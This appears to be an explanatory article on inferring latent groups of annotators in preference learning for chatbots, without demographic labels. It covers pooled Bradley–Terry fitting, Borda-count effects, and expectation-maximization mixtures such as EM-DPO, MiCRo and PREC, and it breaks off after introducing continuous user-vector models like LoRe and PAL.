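# Discovering Latent Annotator Groups Without Demographic Labels in Preference Learning

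## What is a latent annotator group, and why look for one without demographic labels?

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. People called annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one, and training then moves the model towards the kind of response they picked. Annotators often disagree, and some of their disagreement follows a pattern. For example, someone who prefers a short answer to a cooking question may well prefer a short answer to a legal question too. A latent annotator group is a set of annotators who share such a pattern, meaning that one scoring function describes all their choices. The group is "latent" because it affects the data but nobody recorded who belongs to it, so researchers have to infer membership from the choices.

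Most training fits one model to all annotators, without accounting for their disagreement. Some researchers instead group annotators by recorded traits such as gender, age or country. Methods that infer latent groups don't need this information, though most need a record of which choices came from the same person.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Take a single comparison. The prompt asks how vaccines work, response A runs to five paragraphs, response B to two sentences, and the annotator picks A. A reward model is a function r that gives every response to a prompt a score, and researchers fit it so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For that they need a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

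P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 points gives 98%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted scores as a target. It trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The penalized problem has an exact solution, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out along with its consequences for people who disagree. Write π₀ for the original model's probability of a response and π for the trained model's. Then

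r(A) − r(B) = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

DPO substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It still has an implicit reward function, so it has the same problem as a reward model when annotators are divided.

### What a pooled model makes of disagreement

Both procedures normally rest on a pooled model, meaning that they treat everyone's comparisons as if one person had made them. Suppose that 70% of annotators score a detailed answer 4 points above a brief one, and the other 30% score it 4 points below. The majority picks the detailed answer 98% of the time and the minority 2% of the time, so the share of choices that go to the detailed answer is

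0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.69

Given enough data, the pooled model reproduces this 69%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 0.8. That difference describes someone who mildly prefers detail, but nobody in the population has that mild preference.

With a third response, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores can no longer fit the pooled choices. Suppose both groups place a medium-length answer exactly halfway between the other two, 2 points from each. Detailed then beats medium in 65% of choices, and medium beats brief in 65%. A single set of scores that matches those two figures predicts that detailed beats brief in 78% of choices, but the true figure is 69%. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in general, one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. The pooled fit must therefore compromise between groups, using a rule that its users did not choose.

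Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count when there is hidden context. Hidden context is any information that affects an annotator's judgment but does not enter the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. A response's Borda count, named after an old voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another response, taken over all the available alternatives and the whole population of annotators. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the result is best read as a strong tendency.

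A Borda count measures how often a response wins, but not how much the outcome matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Training on pooled preferences teaches the assistant not to mention the grant, even though the average benefit of mentioning it is positive.

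Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a numerical example in which 70% of users score an option 1 point above the alternative and 30% score it M points below. With M at 10, the option's average score relative to the alternative is 0.7 − 3, or −2.3, but it still wins 51% of the choices, so the pooled model recommends it. Raising M to 100 doesn't change this, because the minority already rejects the option almost every time. Aouad et al. also show that when scores are linear in a response's features and those features are normally distributed, pooled fitting weights each user by the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks a given response from a pair. This variance is 0.25 on a pair where the user chooses 50/50 and about 0.02 where the user chooses 98/2.

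A "strong preference" in the Bradley–Terry sense is a predictable one, so an annotator who always picks the shorter answer out of habit gets the same large score as one who has a pressing reason to. Giving intense preferences more weight is not always an improvement either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that pooled fitting gets the average ranking right if people's deviations from the average score are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. A consistent taste for length violates that condition, because someone who scores long answers above the average will score short ones below it.

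The compromise can also please nobody. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups rate summaries. The first gives a long summary 4 points, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short, and the third gives the medium summary 1 point and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of choices, so it has the highest Borda count. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* by simulating one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A single model trained on both annotators' choices favored lukewarm coffee. They then repeated the experiment with a language model and about 33,000 simulated comparisons,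 half from an annotator who favored short sentences and half from one who favored long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than a model of either annotator did.

Another problem with Borda counts is that they depend on which alternatives were offered. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each alternative came up for comparison, without changing anyone's opinions, could reorder the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and for 136 it changed the top answer.

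Hidden context also causes problems in real preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of one safe response and one "jailbroken" response, which contained harmful content elicited by a trick prompt. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the jailbroken response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for the model trained on both. The hidden variable here was the annotators' instructions rather than their tastes, but a reward model that receives neither as input can't treat the two differently.

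### Labels, identifiers and anonymous comparisons

What anyone can do about this depends on what the dataset stores beside each choice. Writers on the subject often run three situations together.

In the most informative case, the annotators' demographic labels are known. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) uses such data on hateful and toxic posts. Each training example includes the text, the annotator's demographic group, the group the text is about, and the judgment, so there is no need to infer the annotator's group.

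Some datasets identify annotators only by a code, which shows which judgments came from the same person but not who that person is. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes assembling simulated juries from individual reward models, uses data of this kind. Each record contains two outcomes, the annotator's choice between them, and the annotator's number. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that their method needs only ordinary RLHF data with several comparisons from the same annotator, which are easy to get when annotators work in batches.

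Finally, the comparisons may be anonymous, with no link between any two of them. "Without demographic labels" covers both this situation and the previous one, but they differ greatly in what a researcher can learn. For example, anonymous comparisons of detailed and brief answers can't distinguish the 70/30 population from one in which everyone is alike and picks the detailed answer 69% of the time, because the overall rate is 69% in both. Linking two comparisons per person, on different prompts, reveals the difference. In the uniform population, 48% of people pick the detailed answer both times (0.69 × 0.69). In the divided one, 68% do, nearly all of them from the majority. The evidence for groups is in the correlation between one person's choices, which is lost when comparisons are stored anonymously.

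Some group structure can be recovered from anonymous data if the modeler makes strong enough assumptions. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the iced-coffee drinker from the hot-coffee drinker without identifiers, but the same approach failed on their sentence-length data. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws a similar lesson from work by Chidambaram and colleagues on DPO, that choices between two responses can mix the signals of different subpopulations so that they can't be separated without additional structure. Proofs of this limit cover even the modest aim of ranking responses by their average score.

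### From questionnaires to preference data

Social scientists also work with identifier-only data, because a questionnaire keeps each respondent's answers together. In 1950 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed what became latent class analysis. It assumes that respondents fall into a small number of classes and that, within a class, answers to different questions are statistically independent. Any correlation between answers in the whole population must then come from the mixing of classes. The 68% above is a calculation of this kind, with two classes of 70% and 30%. Replacing the probabilities of answering yes with Bradley–Terry probabilities gives the mixture model of preference learning, in which each annotator belongs to one of K latent groups with its own reward function.

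Albert Madansky's encyclopedia article *Latent Structure* retells Lazarsfeld's example of ethnocentrism among American soldiers in the Second World War. Researchers could not measure ethnocentrism directly, so they asked three yes-or-no questions, including whether the European allies were much superior in strategy and fighting morale. The model posits two classes, presumably the ethnocentric soldiers and the rest. The data cannot support more than two, because three yes-or-no questions produce eight patterns of answers and therefore only seven independent frequencies. A two-class model already has seven unknowns, which are one population share and six probabilities of answering yes. A third class would raise the number of unknowns to eleven.

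The other precursor comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes when the true answer is unavailable. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden quantity and refitting the model to that estimate. Most mixtures of reward models are also fitted with EM. In the study's data, a handful of anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) explains that the hidden class in this model belongs to the patient. Each patient has one true category, and each rater has an error matrix, a table of the probability of each rating given each true category.

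Preference learning kept the algorithm but moved the hidden class from the item to the annotator, which changes how disagreement is interpreted. If someone applied Dawid and Skene's model to the vaccine question and took the detailed answer to be truly better, the model would assign a 98% error rate to the 30% who like brief answers. Treating disagreement as error makes sense when raters judge a patient's fitness for surgery, but not when they judge the length of an explanation, because, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) similarly objects that current training averages preferences and so treats disagreement as noise when it is often meaningful. Poddar and colleagues likewise aim to model divergence between people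 who may all be rational, and leave inconsistency to other work.

The older aim still matters, though, because annotators do misread prompts and click carelessly. People who make the same mistake also make correlated choices, so a mixture model will give them their own group. After the model is fitted, someone has to look at what a group's members chose and judge whether they share a legitimate preference or an error.

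### Reasons to go without labels, and a reason to want them

The most common reason to look for groups without demographic labels is that the labels do not exist. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of disagreement in content moderation, could compare language models with demographic groups of annotators on only one of its datasets, because the others lacked a balanced spread of socio-demographic traits. Privacy is another obstacle, since religion, ethnicity and political opinion are plausible sources of disagreement, but European data protection law forbids organizations from processing such data without a special ground such as explicit consent. An annotator identifier is less intrusive, although linking hundreds of one person's judgments to it still creates a kind of profile.

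A more interesting reason is that the recorded categories may be the wrong ones. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts annotators who judged whether tweets were sexist into three clusters based on how they labeled. For annotators of English tweets, cluster membership had no significant association with age, ethnicity, education, country or even gender. The tests took one trait at a time, so a combination of traits might still do better, and the result may not carry over to choices between two chatbot responses, which are a different task from giving a tweet a yes-or-no label. Still, splitting these annotators by gender would have missed most of their disagreement.

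One argument against relying on latent groups is that they make it harder to hold developers accountable. People who know they are women over sixty, or Kenyans, can ask how many of the annotators were like them, check how the trained model treats them, and object if it treats them badly. They can't do this for an inferred "group 2", because nobody knows that they belong to it. Any name the group has is a researcher's interpretation of a column of probabilities, and the group may disappear in a new fit with a different number of groups. Madansky similarly warned that the two classes of soldiers might have no reasonable interpretation, let alone the one the researchers hoped for. A developer can partly address this by training on inferred groups and checking the results against recorded demographic groups, but that requires collecting labels from at least some of the annotators.

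## How does expectation-maximization sort annotators into groups?

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates which group each annotator belongs to and a reward model for each group, when neither is known at the start. It begins with a guess and alternates between two steps, each using the result of the other. One step assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices. The other fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons.

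### The mixture likelihood

EM judges a guess by its likelihood, which is the probability that the guess gives to the choices people actually made. Suppose there are K latent groups. Group k makes up a share ηₖ of the population and has the reward function rₖ. If annotator i belonged to group k, the probability of all of i's choices would be the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities over i's comparisons j:

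Lᵢₖ = Πⱼ σ(rₖ(chosen response) − rₖ(rejected response))

Since nobody knows i's group, the probability of i's choices is an average over the groups, with the population shares as weights:

Lᵢ = Σₖ ηₖ Lᵢₖ

Multiplying Lᵢ over all annotators gives the likelihood of the dataset.

The product over a person's comparisons is inside the sum over groups because a person stays in the same group across comparisons. Without annotator identifiers, every comparison would need its own sum. The product is valid only if a person's choices are independent given their group, as in Lazarsfeld's latent classes. Ten comparisons on nearly identical prompts therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence about someone's group, even if together they provide no more evidence than one would.

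A pooled reward model is easy to train because its log-likelihood is a sum with one term per comparison. In a mixture, the sum over groups lies inside the logarithm, so the best reward function for one group depends on the reward functions of all the others. EM splits this joint problem into K separate fits, one per group, each similar to training a pooled model.

### The two steps

The first step, called the E-step, holds the reward models and population shares fixed and calculates each annotator's responsibilities. The responsibility γᵢₖ is the probability that annotator i belongs to group k, given i's choices:

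γᵢₖ = ηₖ Lᵢₖ / Lᵢ

This is Bayes' rule, with the population share as the probability before anyone has seen i's choices.

Suppose two equally common types of annotator choose between a longer and a shorter answer. Type A picks the longer answer 80% of the time and type B 30%. Someone who has made one choice, for the longer answer, belongs to type A with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. For someone who picked the longer answer in four comparisons out of five, the probability is

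(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 0.94

An annotator's odds of being type A are multiplied by 2.7 (0.8 / 0.3) each time they choose the longer answer and by 0.29 (0.2 / 0.7) each time they choose the shorter one.

A responsibility measures only how well one type fits a person relative to the other, so it can be close to 0 or 1 even when neither type describes that person. For example, someone who picks the longer answer 56% of the time is about halfway between the two types. But after 100 comparisons, that person would have a 0.08 probability of being type A if they had picked the longer answer 55 times, and a 0.88 probability if they had picked it 57 times.

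The second step, the M-step, holds the responsibilities fixed and updates everything else. Each group's new population share is its average responsibility across the n annotators. Each group's new reward model is a fit to everyone's comparisons, in which annotator i's comparisons have weight γᵢₖ:

new ηₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ γᵢₖ

new rₖ = the reward function that maximizes Σᵢ γᵢₖ log Lᵢₖ

Suppose three annotators picked the longer answer four times, three times and once out of five. Under the starting values above, their responsibilities for type A are 0.935, 0.608 and 0.017. The average, 0.52, becomes type A's new share. The weighted refit changes type A's rate of picking the longer answer from 80% to 72%, and type B's from 30% to 34%. The next E-step uses these new values, and the two steps repeat until the values barely change.

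Every annotator counts equally towards the population shares, but the refit of each group's reward model sums over comparisons. If two annotators have the same responsibility for a group, one with 500 comparisons therefore has a hundred times as much influence on the group's reward model as one with five.

When the items are a short fixed list, such as candidates in an election, the refit can use a simple formula. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives one that Gormley and Murphy applied to mixtures in 2008. An item's new strength is its weighted number of wins divided by a weighted sum, taken over its contests, of the reciprocal of the contestants' combined strength. A reward model that reads text has no such formula, so developers refit it by gradient descent.

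Alternating the two steps never lowers the likelihood, provided that each refit improves the weighted fit. The reason is an inequality that holds for any weights qₖ that add up to 1:

log Lᵢ ≥ Σₖ qₖ log(ηₖ Lᵢₖ) + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when the weights are equal. The E-step sets the weights to the responsibilities, which makes the right-hand side equal to the likelihood. The M-step then raises the right-hand side, which raises the likelihood too.

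EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop before reaching the highest possible value, and many solutions can be equally good. In the length example with only one comparison per annotator, any rates and shares that give the right overall percentage fit perfectly, and if EM starts with one of these solutions, it returns that same one.

### Hard and soft assignment

The procedure above uses soft assignment, which divides each annotator between groups in proportion to the responsibilities. Hard assignment puts each annotator entirely into the most probable group and refits each group's reward model to its members' comparisons. In the example above, the first two annotators would go to type A and the third to type B. The new rates would be 70% and 20%, further apart than the 72% and 34% from soft assignment.

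Hard assignment can settle on wrong values even with an unlimited number of annotators. Suppose half are type A and half type B, each makes five comparisons, and both procedures start from the true rates and shares. Soft assignment leaves these values unchanged. Hard assignment puts everyone who picked the longer answer at least three times in type A, which includes 94% of the real type A but also 16% of the real type B. After the refit, type A's estimated rate is still about 80%, but type B's has dropped to 24% and type A's share has risen to 55%. Further rounds change nothing, because everyone stays in the same group. More comparisons per person would largely fix this; with 20 each, hard assignment misplaces about 1% of type A and 0.5% of type B.

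*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early algorithm for sorting annotators this way. The algorithm starts with one pretrained reward model per group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices, regardless of each group's share of the population. It then trains each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until convergence. A training method that favors the worst-off group then uses the resulting reward models.

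Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting on annotators simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4's instructions came from earlier work by Jang and colleagues and formed three opposing pairs:

- choose a response that an elementary school student could easily understand, or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand
- choose a concise response, or a very informative one that leaves out no background
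- choose a friendly and funny response, or an unfriendly one

For each pair, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 30 simulated users from one group with 30 from the other and trained two reward models based on Tulu2-7B, an open language model. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had placed all 60 users in the correct groups. The results were similar for all three pairs.

This shows that the algorithm works when the groups are very easy to find, as they were in this test. The researchers planted exactly two groups of equal size and set the algorithm to find two. Everyone in a group followed the same instruction, so there were no individual tastes to make the groups harder to separate. The two instructions in each pair were also close to opposites. When the researchers trained a single reward model on the first pair, with ten users from one group for every one from the other, it predicted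 the minority's choices only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Annotators are much easier to sort when the groups disagree sharply. If one group picks the longer answer 98% of the time and the other 2%, sorting on five comparisons per person misplaces only about one annotator in 13,000. If the rates are 80% and 30%, it misplaces 6% of the first group and 16% of the second. Real groups may be even closer, and they may agree on all but a few prompts.

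### One language model per group

Soft assignment also works with direct preference optimization (DPO). Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, call their version EM-DPO. The final version of the paper appeared in 2026. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make K copies of the original language model, one for each group, and set every population share to 1/K. Use K-means, a standard method for sorting data points into K clusters, to get a first assignment of annotators.
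2. Calculate how probable each annotator's choices are under each group's language model. The DPO formula gives the score difference between two responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability.
3. Combine these probabilities with the population shares to get each annotator's responsibilities.
4. Average the responsibilities to get new population shares. Train each group's language model with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's comparisons by that person's responsibility for the group.
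5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The algorithm outputs K language models and a set of responsibilities for every annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds with Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, since each has its own model. The models can share some of their parameters, but then they must all be trained together. For users whose type is unknown, a further algorithm combines the models into one while limiting the worst loss to any group.

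The first assignment matters because EM cannot separate annotators when all the copies are identical. Every copy makes the same predictions, so each annotator's responsibilities are all 1/K. Every copy then trains on the same weighted data and learns the same thing, apart from random differences in training such as the order of the examples. The likelihood improves at first, but all K copies approach the pooled model. That solution is a saddle point, where EM can stall even though a small difference between the copies would let it move towards a better solution.

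Other bad starting points lead to local optima, where every small change makes the fit worse but a very different grouping would fit better. For example, if the first assignment separates people by tone, the refitted models may predict reactions to tone so well that later rounds never regroup people by length, even if they differ more over length. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This takes little compute for a questionnaire with a few yes-or-no items, but a lot when each run trains several language models.

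Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point, and suggest basing the first assignment on annotators' demographics or a language model's judgments. If EM starts from demographic groups, later rounds can still move annotators between groups, though a local optimum could keep the final groups close to the starting ones. For mixtures of ranking models, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* describes a method Nguyen and Zhang developed in 2023, which finds a starting point by clustering the data and then estimating scores by least squares.

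Someone who only wants to know how responses rank on average may not need a mixture. Aouad and colleagues call inference for such mixtures notoriously difficult and propose a "sign estimator" that avoids it. The estimator fits a reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how large its score differences are. With enough data, it recovers the average ranking if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. A 70/30 split into opposing groups breaks that condition. The method also doesn't identify who disagrees with whom.

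EM-DPO also assumes that prompts are independent of annotator type. Each group has the same chance of receiving any given prompt, so the prompt's probability cancels out of the responsibility formula and only the choices count. The assumption is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to paid annotators at random, but less so when people write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies preference learning from a platform's users, points out that the platform can't freely assign users' prompts to annotators.

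Suppose most programmers prefer brief answers and send most of the coding questions. A coding question would then be evidence of the sender's type even before the sender had chosen between any answers, but EM-DPO would ignore it. Worse, if one set of users asks mainly about code and another mainly about cooking, each language model may become better at predicting choices on the topic it was trained on most. EM could then sort people by subject, even if they all have the same taste in answers.

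### Kinds of judgment instead of groups of people

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the opposite choice about prompts. Their mixture lets the weights depend on the prompt, but it doesn't keep track of annotators. The probability that someone prefers one response to another is

P(chosen over rejected | prompt x) = Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(chosen) − rₖ(rejected))

A small neural network called a router calculates fₖ(x), the weight of reward function k for prompt x. The sum now applies to each comparison separately, so each one has its own hidden category. If someone wants accuracy in a medical answer and humor in a birthday poem, a different reward function can apply to each, whereas EM-DPO would have to find one that covers both.

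Shen and colleagues train the reward functions and the router together by gradient descent, without separate E- and M-steps. The effect on the reward functions is similar to that of expectation-maximization, because the gradient weights each one by its responsibility for the comparison. They also add a penalty that pushes the router towards equal weights, to keep it from assigning all the data to one reward function.

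The "subpopulations" that the model had to separate were standards of judgment rather than groups of people with different tastes. The researchers built them from two public datasets in which each response had ratings on several dimensions, such as correctness and verbosity in one and humor and scientific rigor in the other. They turned each dimension into its own set of comparisons, in which the response with the higher rating won. They then removed ties, left out training pairs with the same winner on every dimension, and mixed the rest together without annotator identifiers.

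Expectation-maximization separated the annotator groups fairly well. On RPR, the dataset with nine dimensions, one of the ten learned reward functions agreed with the clarity ratings on every test pair and with the factual accuracy ratings on 96%, but with the creativity ratings on only 33%. Another agreed with creativity on 90% and with clarity on 28%. When the researchers picked the best of the ten for each dimension, the average accuracy was 92%, compared with 66% for a single reward model. Picking the best of ten gives the mixture an advantage, but an ensemble with the same advantage averaged only 76%. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, the best reward functions averaged 81% and the single model 76%.

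Letting the weights depend on the prompt improved accuracy less than using a mixture did. Compared with fixed weights, prompt-dependent weights gave a relative accuracy gain of 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2.

To use the mixture for a particular person, a developer still has to know which standard that person wants. Shen and colleagues gave the router a written description of the desired standard and trained it on 50 labeled examples per dimension. Accuracy was then 82% on RPR and 78% on HelpSteer2. The method is useful when a user can state a preference, but its reward functions can't show, for example, that 30% of annotators consistently like brief answers, because it doesn't link comparisons made by the same annotator. It also doesn't check whether the reward functions represent harmful preferences. Shen and colleagues warn that some may, and recommend testing each one on safety data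 and disabling those that favor unsafe responses.

### When a group loses its members

The penalty in MiCRo addresses a problem that can be permanent under hard assignment. Suppose that type A picks the longer answer 80% of the time and type B 30%, and that every annotator has made several hundred comparisons. The two models start with rates of 50% and 1%. The first model fits both types better, so the algorithm assigns every annotator to it. That model then moves to 55%, the population average, and still fits both types better than the second model, which has no data to learn from. The second group therefore stays empty, and the result is the same as fitting one model to all the annotators.

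*The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) analyzes this failure in a related setting. In federated learning, many devices help train a model without sharing their data. In the clustered version, a server keeps several models and each device uses the one that best fits its data, which is the same assignment rule as in MaxMin-RLHF. For two latent groups of devices and two models, the paper identifies a region of starting points from which the same model fits both groups better, the updates keep it that way, and the other model never receives any data.

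A group with few members is also at risk, because its reward model can overfit their comparisons, mistakes included, and then predict other people's choices so badly that nobody new joins. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy between hard and soft assignment. Their method, PREC, groups robot users by their opinions of how the robot moves. Each user labels short stretches of movement good or bad, so the model gives the probability of a "good" label instead of the probability of a choice between two responses.

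PREC first trains a shared network on everyone's movement data, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. It then fits one small reward model per group on top of this network. The E-step uses hard assignment, placing each user in the most probable group. In the "leaky" M-step, a user's labels have weight 1 in the assigned group and a small weight (0.05 in the experiments) in every other group.

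The leak affects small groups most. If 30 users have equal numbers of labels, the only member of a one-person group contributes a weight of 1 and the other 29 users together contribute 1.45, so the group's reward model stays close to what most people like. In a group of 15, the members contribute 15 and everyone else 0.75, so the leak hardly matters. The leak protects a group from its members' labeling errors, but it also dilutes the reward model of a very small minority with unusual tastes.

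Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed population shares, their procedure never decreases the lower bound on the likelihood that justifies ordinary EM. In this bound, the weights q are the leaky weights, scaled to add up to 1. These usually differ from the responsibilities, which leaves the bound below the likelihood, so the proof does not rule out that the likelihood itself could fall.

The experiments used scripted users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each of 30 users cared to different degrees about three qualities, such as stable posture and energy efficiency, and labeled 50 stretches of movement. The researchers evaluated the groups with a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when users' true preferences are closer to those of their own group than to the next nearest group's.

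| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The best alternatives had an advantage because they used the three qualities directly, while PREC had to learn from raw movement data. But they estimated each user's preferences separately before grouping the users, so errors from sparse labels carried over into the groups. PREC pools the labels of similar users while forming the groups, which helps more as the number of groups grows and the differences between them get smaller.

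The leak made a modest difference. The researchers trained a robot controller for each group and scored how well it suited the group's members on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the leak lowered the average score by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the robot. The largest loss was among the worst-off 30% of one robot's users, whose score fell from 0.48 to 0.36. The benefit also depended on the shared network. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary one, adding the leak raised the average score for two robots and lowered it for the other two.

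Sorting people into groups helped most when each person had given few labels. On one of the robots, with 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better than either a single pooled model or a separate model for every user. With 500 each, the separate models had the highest average score. Kim and colleagues think groups are still useful with that many labels, because a manufacturer may have to validate every controller it deploys, and regulatory requirements make thousands of individual controllers impractical for a medical device such as a powered exoskeleton.

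## How do models represent annotators on a continuous range instead of in groups?

A mixture model cannot accurately represent someone whose tastes fall between two groups, no matter how many comparisons that person makes. A separate reward model for each annotator would avoid this problem, but most annotators make too few comparisons to train one.

Continuous latent models train one shared model on everyone's comparisons and give each annotator a user vector, a list of numbers that adjusts the shared model to that person's preferences. Two annotators can then be nearly alike, completely opposed or anything in between. Continuous latent models differ mainly in what the numbers represent and how the models estimate them.

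### Weights on shared reward functions

In the simplest version, the numbers are weights. The model has K reward functions that all annotators share, and annotator i's own reward function is a weighted sum of them:

rᵢ(response) = Σₖ wᵢₖ Rₖ(response)

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, learns the shared functions and each annotator's weights together by making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. "Low rank" describes a table of scores with a row for each annotator and a column for each possible response. If K functions are enough, every row is a weighted combination of the same K rows. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict how someone would rate a film from a few of their other ratings.

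These weights are the proportions in which an annotator's preferences combine R₁ and R₂, whereas the responsibilities in a mixture model are the probabilities that the annotator belongs to each group. Suppose R₁ scores a detailed answer 4 points above a brief one, and R₂ scores it 4 points below. An annotator with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has a score difference of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4, or 1.6, and picks the detailed answer 83% of the time. For an annotator with responsibilities of 0.7 and 0.3, there is a 70% chance that they pick it 98% of the time and a 30% chance that they pick it 2% of the time. More comparisons would push the responsibilities towards 0 or 1, but the weights would settle at 0.7 and 0.3.

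In the experiments, each shared function is a linear function of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a response. Unlike the refit in EM, the training objective averages over each annotator's comparisons before summing across annotators, so annotators with more comparisons don't get more influence.

To add a new annotator, a developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the K weights. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed reward factorization, which has the same structure. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, they showed that as few as ten comparisons are enough to infer a new user's weights.

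LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. It therefore can't represent an annotator who dislikes what a shared function rewards, unless another function rewards the opposite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* drops this restriction, so a single function can describe people on both sides of a question.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users whose scores were weighted averages of the scores from ten existing reward models. They trained on 1,000 users and then gave the model nine comparisons from each of 1,000 new users. When each user's weight was almost entirely on one reward model, LoRe predicted 93% of the new users' choices, compared with 86% for a pooled model. When the weights were spread more evenly, the figures were 96% and 93%. The test suits LoRe because the simulated users fit its central assumption exactly. Real annotators, covered in a later section,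 are a harder test.

### Distances from an ideal point

A blend of "longer is better" and "shorter is better" can't describe someone who likes medium-length answers, because it favors the longest answer, the shortest, or no particular length, depending on the weights. LoRe could learn a separate function that rewards medium length, but another kind of model represents such preferences directly.

In the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced, every person has a favorite point in some space of features and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to AI preference data by making each annotator's ideal point a blend of K prototype points that everyone shares:

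aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ

P(A chosen over B) = h(‖f(B) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(aᵢ)‖²)

The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1. The function h, which can be the logistic function, turns the difference between the two squared distances into a probability. The mapping f is a small neural network that Chen and colleagues train along with the prototypes and weights. They include it because two responses can be close together in a language model's internal representation and still seem very different to a person.

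For example, suppose length is the only feature and we leave out f. One prototype is a 50-word answer and the other is a 250-word answer. An annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on them has an ideal length of 100 words. Measured in hundreds of words, an 80-word answer is 0.2 from the ideal and a 200-word answer is 1.0 from it. The squared distances differ by 0.96, so with the logistic function this annotator picks the 80-word answer 72% of the time.

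One ideal point may not suit every prompt, since the same person could want a long explanation of vaccines and a short recipe. Chen and colleagues therefore have a second version in which each prototype depends on the prompt. This version scores a response by how well the response's direction in the feature space matches the annotator's ideal direction, instead of by its distance from the ideal point. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of weighting shared reward functions.

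A developer can start someone who has made no comparisons with the average of the earlier annotators' weights. Once that person has made some comparisons, the developer fits their weights without changing the prototypes or the mapping.

### Directions from anonymous comparisons

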